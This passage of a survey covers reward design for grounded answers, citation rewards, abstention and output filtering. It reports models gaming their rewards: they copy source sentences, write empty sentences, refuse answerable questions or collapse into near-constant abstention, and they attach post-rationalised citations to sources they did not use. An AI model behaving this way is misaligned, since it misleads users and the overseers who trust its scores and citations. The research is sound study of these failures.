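The policy left out details and did little extra copying. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one (astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth"). Average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. People also rated the new summaries as better at covering the important points, so these omissions did little harm in one-sentence summaries.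 The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

### How copying raises the reward

A longer answer can include whole sentences from its sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* studies what happens when the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, according to a small detector. It counts a sentence as *copied* if at least half of its words fall within word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages. All other sentences are *authored*. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the detector accepts, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

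R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the detector accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of authored ones. If the policy raises its copied share from 40% to 70%, the reward rises from 0.86 to 0.905, although its own writing is no better. Its writing could even get worse, because at 70% copying, the share of authored sentences the detector accepts could fall from 80% to 65% before the reward dropped back to 0.86.

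The gap between s_c and s_a is large. In answers from four untrained models, the detector rejected authored sentences between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the questions. Human labels on another 131,000 sentences show the same pattern, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. Accepting copied sentences is therefore correct, but the source's author wrote them, so they are not evidence that the model can write supported sentences itself.

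### What the policy learns

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. They prompted it to answer in its own words. *Exact match* is the share of the known short answers that appear in the model's text. An *empty* sentence is one that the detector would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

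| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

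Plain GRPO came close to a perfect reward, but its answers were much less useful. After training, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B used a different shortcut and copied very little. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which earned a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5.

The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. The researchers tried only one penalty strength, but they argue that a stronger penalty would not help because it would reduce the gain in reward along with the shortcuts.

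The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the copied share from the reward, just large enough that a copied sentence would earn no more on average than one the policy wrote itself. The penalty reduced copying, but the policy then declined most questions. Across all models and datasets, nearly half of its refusals were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

Training on preference pairs also increased copying, because the better-supported answer in a pair tends to copy more. When the researchers matched the two answers in each pair for copying, the trained model still copied somewhat more than before (44.9%). Well-supported sentences may stay close to the source's wording even when they aren't copied, and the model may have learned to prefer that closeness.

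An all-or-nothing reward shortens answers here too. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave credit for an answer about a long document only if the document supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and lack of detail. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of such questions, the share of fully supported answers from the model MiMo-7B rose from 35% to 82%. The average number of supported claims per answer fell from about 12 to about six, and the average number of unsupported claims fell from about two to 0.3. Rewarding the model for making as many claims as the original model brought back some detail but gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards they compared.

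### Comparing sentences instead of answers

GRPO scores whole answers, which is part of the problem. Suppose the policy writes two answers of three sentences each. The passages support all three sentences in the first answer, but one of those sentences is copied. The second answer has two supported sentences in the policy's own words and one unsupported sentence. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the second answer less likely.

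*Copying Is Not Grounding* used real samples to measure which sentences GRPO would make more likely. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72% of the copied ones, 76% of the substantive, supported ones that the model wrote in its own words, and 59% of the empty ones. The training signal therefore does little to favor good sentences over copied or empty ones.

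The proposed remedy, authored-sentence credit, gives each sentence its own score. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying.** Less than half of it is copied.
- **Emptiness.** The detector does not accept it when given only the question.
- **Support.** The detector gives a probability p above 1/2 that the passages support it.

The credit for a sentence that passes is 1 + log₂ p. This is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.49 at p = 0.7 and 1 at p = 1, so credit rises with the detector's confidence. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average over every sentence in the answers sampled for that question. In the example above, if p = 1 for the four good sentences, the average credit is 0.67. Each good sentence is 0.33 above the average, whichever answer it is in, and the copied and unsupported sentences are each 0.67 below it.

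The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. Across these 20 combinations of model and dataset, the new method cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. The alternatives (the KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a plain support reward for each sentence) cut the error rate nearly as much, by 31–36%, but in 55 of 60 results the models trained with them also copied more, wrote emptier or shorter answers, or refused more often. Models trained with the new method showed none of these changes in any combination.

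The error rates were often low before training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. In the hardest case, Llama-3.2-3B on questions written by experts, the rate fell from 41% to 25%, so a quarter of the model's own sentences still lacked support. An automatic judge not used in training produced these figures. In a separate check, people found 33% of sentences unsupported in Llama-3.1-8B's answers before training and 25% after.

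The 46% increase overstates what readers gained, because rewording a sentence that the model would once have copied raises the count of supported authored sentences without telling the reader anything new. Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew only from 97 to 109 words. Averaged over the three datasets with reference answers, the share of the reference's main points that an answer covered rose from 45.0% to 46.8%. Comparisons of whole answers by two language models did not clearly favor either the trained or the original models. People preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, and the rest were ties.

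Both parts of the method seem necessary. Scoring sentences separately but only for support led to more copying than in the original model in every combination. Keeping the three tests but comparing whole answers raised the error rate on four of the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B.

The copying test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A policy could therefore learn to pass by changing just enough words. That did not happen here, as close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations, but it might with a longer run or a larger model.

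### When the passages do not contain the answer

Authored-sentence credit also made the models refuse less often, since a refusal receives no credit. Most of the original models' refusals had been justified, because the passages did not answer the question. The trained models answered most of these questions anyway. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in these answers were unsupported by the passages, but a supported sentence can still be useless as an answer, and an automatic judge usually preferred the refusal.

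Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, trained a model to decide whether the evidence is sufficient before it answers. They took questions for which annotators had marked the key passages and ran several search programs on each question. They made sure the results included the key passages for half of the questions, and replaced those passages with others for the rest. This procedure labels each example as answerable or not without further human work, much as planting errors in true sentences produces labels for a detector.

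The model earns its reward in stages, with 0.5 for an answer in the right format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient and the model recognises this, it also earns credit for quoting the key sentences and for giving the right answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the model has to say so, and any answer it then offers from memory earns nothing.

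The table compares methods applied to Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. TrustAlign trains on preference pairs, and ARENA uses reinforcement learning with a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence.

| Training | Right answer when evidence is present | Says so when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% |
| TrustAlign | 11% | 97% |
| ARENA | 91% | 39% |
| GRACE | 92% | 66% |

TrustAlign made the model refuse almost everything, and ARENA made it answer when it shouldn't have. GRACE improved only slightly on no training for these questions. Its gain was larger on questions about research papers, where the model recognised missing evidence 75% of the time, up from 42%, though its right answers fell from 79% to 74%. Results depended on the starting model. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused far too often on HotpotQA. After training, it answered many more questions correctly but recognised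 missing evidence only 45% of the time, down from 89%. GRACE also needs the key sentences marked in advance, which few datasets provide.

Deciding when to abstain is harder for a model that runs its own searches, because missing evidence may only mean that it searched badly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave such a model, Qwen2.5-7B, a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. It ended up abstaining 99.9% of the time. A model that has not yet learned to search may be right less than 5% of the time, in which case abstaining earns a higher average reward. Fine-tuning the model first on 5,000 worked examples of searches prevented it from collapsing into near-constant abstention. Penalties for wrong answers can cause the same collapse.

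They then made the reward for abstaining depend on the question. The reward is 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on the question before this training and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. A further correction applies when the model abstains more or less often than expected. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Before the correction, answering is the better choice when the chance of being right is above about 25%.

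With this reward, right answers fell from 55% to 53% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining did worse on both accuracy and precision, with 49% right answers. The new reward requires an extra pass over the training questions to measure p. Zhang and colleagues point out that it may also lead the model to abstain more on subjects it already handles badly, such as minority cultures.

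Whether a model trained to abstain does so can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on unanswerable questions, and half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" when appropriate. When they left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model never recognised an unanswerable question.

### When copying is what the reader needs

Copying is a fault when someone asks for an explanation in new words, but it can be the best response to a question about a contract, a statute or a drug dosage, where the exact wording matters. A reader can check a quotation by finding it in the source and confirming that the context doesn't change its meaning. To check a paraphrase, the reader also has to decide whether the new words mean the same thing.

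In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured this difference. They had GPT-4 answer questions with quotations joined by a few words of its own, then rewrite those answers more and more freely. People took over 40% longer to check a reworded sentence than a quoted one. When GPT-4 wrote without sources and a separate program added citations afterwards, checking took three times as long, and the citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences.

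The same people found the freer answers more useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four facts about the films and their directors but did not answer the question. The freer version began with "No" and named the two nationalities. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend staying close to quotation where errors have serious consequences and readers check often, and writing more freely elsewhere.

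Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that models which copied more from their sources hallucinated less, so they trained models to copy more. They built preference pairs that favoured answers with more copied text, using only 365 questions with passages. On FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contain false statements that the model is supposed to follow, accuracy was 12 to 25 points higher than with the best competing method.

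That comparison favours their method, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. They also added the correct answer to the preferred texts and wrong answers to some of the others, so the model learned which answer to choose as well as how much to copy. On the simplest questions in another benchmark, which they had not trained on, their version of Llama-3-8B scored 84%, compared with 89% for a rival trained on that benchmark.

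High scores on FaithEval also show the main danger of copying. A model that follows a false passage will repeat the passage's mistakes word for word. Strict copying made the text less fluent, but Long and colleagues got smoother answers by using one prompt to write a draft and another to review it for copying, relevance and readability.

An ordinary support reward may not be enough for developers who want verbatim quotation, although *Copying Is Not Grounding* suggests that it is. In that paper's results, plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that often left out what the question asked for. A good quotation has to be relevant as well as accurate, and the share of supported sentences measures only accuracy. The reward in *GRACE* comes closer to what these developers need because it scores the quoted evidence against the sentences that matter for the question and scores the answer separately.

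## Training models to cite their sources

A reader who can't judge a claim from memory may be able to check it against a short passage. Citation training teaches the generator to supply that passage with the claim. Like a model-written critique, a citation saves the reader from searching for the evidence. A language model can check every answer against its citations during training, so its judgments can be used as a reward.

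### WebGPT and GopherCite

An early example is OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which searched the web and gave references for its answers. OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and raters could check the answers against the references. The project was suggested by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, whose optimism about checking was disputed by Wentworth.

GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), wrote its quotations in a special format so that a program could confirm that each one appeared word for word in the source. People judged whether the quotation supported the answer, which no simple program could do. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it both to choose among several answers and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The system could also decline to answer when its best answer got a low score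 from the reward model.

### A citation reward step by step

Newer systems use a language model as the judge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a *deep research* model, which runs several searches and writes a long report from what it finds. Its search tools return short extracts, or snippets, each with an identifier. The model marks each claim in its report with the identifiers of the snippets that support it. The citation reward works like this:

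1. Split the report into claims and collect the snippets that each claim cites.
2. Score recall, r. The judge gives 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If a claim cites nothing, r is 0 when the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 when it doesn't.
3. Score precision, p. The judge gives 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if not. An uncited claim gets 1.
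4. Combine the two into F1 = 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and average this over all claims.
5. Compute a format score, the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the search really returned.
6. Add 0.6 times the average F1 to 0.4 times the format score.

Scoring the uncited claims matters because models often put citations in the wrong places. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer had five citations attached to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months". A score that covered only the citations would not count the missing one.

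Suppose a short report on Marie Curie makes three claims.

| Claim | Cited snippet | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Gives the place and the year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband and Henri Becquerel | Gives the year and her husband, but not Becquerel | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| She died in 1934 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.56. Both identifiers are real, so the format score is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73.

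The reward would rise to 0.93 if the model found a snippet that fully supported the third claim. Deleting the claim would take much less work and raise the reward to 0.90. Even adding an empty sentence, such as "The next part covers her later life", would raise it to 0.80, because a sentence that needs no citation gets the full score. On its own, this reward favours short and empty reports, much as other support scores do.

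The precision score, p, adds little information. A snippet that supports even part of a claim is relevant to it, so p is 1 whenever r is above 0, unless the judge's ratings are inconsistent. The judge also evaluates all of a claim's snippets together, so adding an irrelevant citation to a well-supported claim doesn't lower the score.

Other parts of the training discourage these shortcuts. The main reward comes from a rubric, a list of what a good report on the question should contain. At each training step, a language model compares eight reports on the same question and writes new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. Shao and colleagues note that these criteria can also penalise new tricks, such as copying snippets word for word to raise the citation score.

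### What the training achieved

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example searches and answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps. They tested it on 100 questions about scientific literature from the AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark. Citation precision measures how often citations support the statements they are attached to, and citation recall measures how many of the statements have proper support. Reinforcement learning raised precision from 65% to 91% and recall from 52% to 72%. The test used a different judge model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to satisfy one particular judge.

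It is hard to say how much of this came from the citation reward. The researchers switched it off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and the extra calls to the judge were slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped. They also continued training from step 650 to 1,300 with and without it, and average scores on four benchmarks were almost the same (60.6 with it and 61.2 without). They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains. But this comparison begins after the reward had levelled off, so it doesn't show that the first 650 steps would have gone as well without it.

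Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, kept the F1 part of the reward and changed the format score to

v · m · (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of cited identifiers that are real, m is the share of cited claims that are more than a trivial fragment, d depends on how the citations are spread through the report, and n is the number of distinct sources divided by six, capped at 1. These terms discourage a model from attaching citations to single words or putting them all in one paragraph, but they also lower the score of a report that needs only two sources. The reward for the Curie report would drop from 0.73 to between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on d. The effect on training is probably small, because d and n together account for at most 2.4% of the total reward.

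Their larger change was to the rubrics. They started from documents, built a tree of sub-questions that the documents could answer, and then wrote the research question and its rubric. To test the rubrics, they took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. A judge using these rubrics scored the original above the altered version in 94% of pairs, compared with 87% when it used rubrics written from the question and a web search.

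The table shows citation scores on the scientific literature benchmark. Zhu and colleagues reported the figures for DR Tulu at 1,000 and 1,900 steps.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned only | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| DR Tulu, 4,000 steps | 90.5% | 71.6% |
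| DeepRubric, fine-tuned only | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

DR Tulu's citation quality was close to its peak after 1,000 training steps, and recall then fell slightly while the citation reward was off. DeepRubric reached a similar level after sampling about a seventh as many reports as DR Tulu had by step 1,900. Neither paper reports a run trained entirely without a citation reward.

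Among commercial research assistants of late 2025, OpenAI Deep Research had a citation precision of 77% and a recall of 43% on the same benchmark. GPT-5 with search had 68% and 46%, Gemini 3 Pro with search 68% and 29%, and Perplexity Deep Research 47% and 38%. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps designed for scientific literature, scored highest on both measures, with 92% precision and 81% recall.

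These figures probably make some of the commercial products look worse than they are. When a product cited only a web address, Shao and colleagues had to download the page to get the evidence. If a program couldn't read the page, the judge had no evidence to check. DR Tulu avoids this problem by citing the exact snippet. Its advantage in the test is partly unfair, but exact snippets also save readers from having to search the page for the evidence.

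### Rewarding the right answer or the right paper

A citation reward can reward a model for citing good evidence even when its final answer is wrong. If only the final answer is rewarded, a search agent can get full reward by taking a shortcut or guessing correctly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses both problems with *citation-aware rubric rewards*, which score whether the agent's reasoning is complete, grounded in sources and connected from one piece of evidence to the next. The method adds this score only when the final answer is right, so a well-supported right answer gets a higher reward than a lucky guess. It needs training questions with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended reports.

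Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, took sentences from computer science papers, removed the citation and trained Qwen3-4B to find the cited paper. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching an index of papers or inspecting a result. The reward was 1 if it chose the right paper and 0 otherwise, with no language model judge involved. Because the model could choose only papers that its searches had returned, it could not invent a reference.

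Training on just 350 passages raised the model's accuracy on 299 new ones from 49% to 60%. Accuracy also rose from 43% to 54% on biomedical papers, although the model had trained only on computer science. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The search results included the right paper 68% of the time, up from 59%, and when they did, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%. Simply searching for the first eight content words of the passage and taking the top result gave an accuracy of 35%.

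This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures agreement with one author. The model gets no reward for citing a different paper that supports the sentence just as well, and it gets full reward for citing a paper that the author cited by mistake. Choi and colleagues treat finding the source and checking its support as separate stages.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

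None of these rewards measures whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the passage it cites. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the supplied documents gives the answer, Berlin. A model may take the answer from the document and cite it, or it may answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees. The answer and the citation are the same either way. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Jonas Wallat and colleagues call answering first and finding a source afterwards *post-rationalisation*. Some systems are designed to work this way.

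If a reader opens the source and finds the claim there, how the model arrived at the claim may not matter. Faithfulness matters more when a reader takes the citation as a sign that the model consulted the source. A model that answers from memory may give the same answer after the source has been corrected. If it looks only for sources that support its answer, it may also miss a document that contradicts the answer.

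Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalisation. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different document and asked again. A model that relies on meaning should not cite a document just because it contains a stray phrase like "Emperor penguin". When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

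Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. One of their cases goes like this:

1. The model reads five passages and answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film. It cites the passage about Ledger.
2. The researchers copy four words of that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
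3. The model answers again with the same instructions. It gives the same answer but now cites the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger is still there.

The control repeats the test without the four words to measure how often the model cites that passage anyway. For a passage that was already among the five, removing the words restores the original input. The model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero. When the researchers swapped in a passage from an unrelated question without the planted words, the model cited it in only 0.2% of cases.

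The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the model cited them without planting, so the control rate was 100%. After planting, the model cited 79–90% of them somewhere in the new answer, so this high rate doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the rate was 11–20%.

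The table shows how often the citation moved to an altered passage that the model had not cited before. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
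| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model switched about one citation in seven to the altered passage on two of the Wikipedia-based datasets, and one in eleven on the third. These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, perhaps partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original citation and could not be added to it.

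None of the three agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search did 3 percentage points worse on the web pages, a difference unlikely to be chance, though it was not significant in two variations of the test. You would expect the lack of improvement, because the agents' rewards never depended on which passage a sentence cited. The study didn't include any models trained with a citation reward like DR Tulu's, so its result is not evidence about them.

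The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. On the Wikipedia-based questions, 7 points is at least half of the base model's rate, so training could have removed a third of these citations without the study detecting it. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, and Search-R1 declined to answer as many as 52% of the questions in one dataset. All four models have 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

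There is also some doubt about what the test measures. A model that cites the cartoon passage once the four words are in it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, though poorly. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked the cases by hand to see how often that explanation fits. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, since a model that answers from memory and then picks the best-matching passage would still cite the right one.

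They suggest using the test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation moves to the passage containing the planted words. The test needs no judge, so this would take little compute, but they have not tried it. A model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where the test always puts them, and otherwise cite as before.

### What a correct citation leaves unchecked

A citation can accurately reflect a source that is wrong. DR Tulu's citation reward depends only on whether the snippet supports the claim, so a claim from a marketing page can receive the same reward as one from a clinical trial. A rubric can favour better sources, but only if it includes a criterion for source quality.

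The source may also contain relevant findings that the snippet omits. If a snippet reports that a drug lowered blood pressure and the next paragraph reports that the effect disappeared after six months, the judge will rate the claim that the drug works as fully supported. The citation reward covers only the claims in the report, so it doesn't penalize leaving out contrary evidence. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of their system. Their test on disease-causing gene variants used an even looser check, in which the judge was told to accept a source when only its title was available, if the title looked relevant to the claim.

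Citations help only if someone checks them. On the scientific literature benchmark, DR Tulu's reports contained 36 citations on average and OpenAI Deep Research's contained 80. Checking all 80 at a minute each would take 80 minutes. Most readers will check a few at most, and if one citation in ten is bad, a reader who checks five at random has a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. Wallat and colleagues warn that citations can create misplaced trust and call for research on how they affect readers. For someone who never opens the sources, a citation is useful mainly if an automatic checker has already compared the source with the claim.

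## Filtering a fixed generator compared with retraining it

An automatic checker can compare each claim with its source and hold back whatever fails before anyone reads the text, which leaves the generator unchanged. A developer could also use the same checker to retrain the generator to make fewer bad claims. In the experiments so far, filtering has been at least as good as retraining for deciding when to abstain. Retraining can improve the answers themselves, which a filter can't do.

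### What a filter releases

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. That leaves 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the error rate among released answers falls from 10% to 1.2%. Coverage, the share of questions answered, falls to 82% because the detector rejects 90 right answers along with 90 wrong ones. Researchers call withholding some answers this way *selective prediction*.

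The same detector does much worse with a weaker generator.

| Right before filtering | Released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, every candidate is wrong. The filter stops most of them, but everything it releases is false.

Long answers are harder to filter. Suppose the 1,000 items are claims in 20 answers, each with 45 true claims and 5 false ones. Rejecting every answer that contains a flagged claim would leave almost nothing, since even an answer with 50 true claims would pass only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Deleting only the flagged claims works better. The average answer keeps 41 claims, of which 1.2% are again false. But if the detector's misses are independent, 41% of the answers still contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.9^5). Deletions can also leave later sentences referring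 to deleted text.

Developers can set the threshold for deleting claims so that a target share of answers should have only supported claims left. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) chooses this threshold using labelled examples. A stricter target generally leaves fewer claims or an empty response. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied this method to agents that choose their own searches. Stricter targets left fewer non-empty answers, but a larger share of those were fully supported. The filter acts only after the agent has finished writing, so it can't make the agent search for better evidence.

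Real detectors are often worse than the one in the example. The best probes from Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of the hallucinated items in long answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They also used a probe to filter answers to SimpleQA's short questions, stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Without the filter, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Filtering enough to reduce its errors meaningfully also removed about half of its correct answers, which they consider too many for practical use.

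A filter can also systematically miss one kind of error. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocked answers if they varied between attempts or had little overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and repeat it consistently, so the gate let through 7 of the 10 answers it should have blocked. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all 10 of these answers, but the model then declined 1 of 10 answerable questions.

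### A learned selector and four retrained policies

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B with short factual questions. Each test had a confidence threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which is the threshold rule described earlier on a different scale.

The researchers built two filters over the unchanged model. For the *calibrated filter*, the model judged its own answer "True" or "False". The researchers used 500 labelled questions to convert the relative probability of those two words into a probability that the answer was right, and released the answer if that probability exceeded the threshold t. The *learned selector* worked the same way, except that they first trained a small set of added weights to recognise right answers, using 8,000 labelled answers to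 2,000 questions.

They also retrained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, in four variants:

- **A** compared sampled responses in groups of four and practised each question at one threshold.
- **B** was the same but compared responses in groups of eight.
- **C** used groups of eight and practised each question at three thresholds.
- **D** was the same as C, but the reward always used a threshold of 0.75, whatever the prompt said.

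They ran each variant with three random seeds and trained the selector three times. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used to train the policies. "Wrong" is the share of released answers that were incorrect. The score is in points per 100 questions, and always abstaining scores 0.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open wrong | NQ-Open score |
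|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Policy A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.8 |
| Policy B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.6 |
| Policy C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Policy D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
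| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the calibrated filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Almost all of the extra answers came at the higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, both released about 40% of the answers, but 16.2% of the selector's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 0.85, the filter released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

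All four policies scored far better than the original model with the same kind of prompt, so reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain. The planned tests measured whether larger groups, practice at several thresholds or a reward tied to the stated threshold helped further. None of these changes improved the score in all three seeds.

The threshold also had little effect on the policies. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered policy C's coverage by only two percentage points. The reward may partly explain this. If all eight sampled responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing each response with the rest of the group cancels the change. The threshold directly affects training only when some of the responses abstain.

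On NQ-Open, every system scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The selector was fitted on TriviaQA alone, and its confidence didn't transfer well enough to NQ-Open. Grading required an exact match with a listed answer, which made the results look somewhat worse than they were. In a check of 150 responses from both datasets, 40 that had been marked wrong were right. With those corrections, the selector's NQ-Open score was −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether it did worse than abstaining.

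This is weak evidence that filtering beats retraining in general. Each policy was trained on only 504 questions, while the selector was trained on 2,000, and none of the planned tests compared a policy directly with the selector. The study also used only one model and one-line answers. Its most useful result for a developer may be the difference in training time, which was 1.9 hours for the three selector runs and 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

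### Better answers or better abstentions

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared filters with trained policies on three models and three sets of factual questions. They adjusted each filter until it released the same share of answers as the policy.

Policies trained with *TruthRL*'s three-valued reward made fewer errors than filters over the original models. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions each system declined. The original models would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that *TruthRL* declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a filter based on semantic entropy and 59.5% of those declined by one based on the answer's probability. *TruthRL* was therefore no better than a good filter at choosing when to abstain. It made fewer errors because training had corrected more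 answers than it had spoiled.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone, with no reward for abstaining, and used a probe to filter their answers. At equal coverage, the filtered answers had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL*'s and 8.1 points lower than that of R-Tuning, the supervised method mentioned earlier. But the advantage over *TruthRL* came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, the error rate with filtering was on average 0.3 points higher than *TruthRL*'s.

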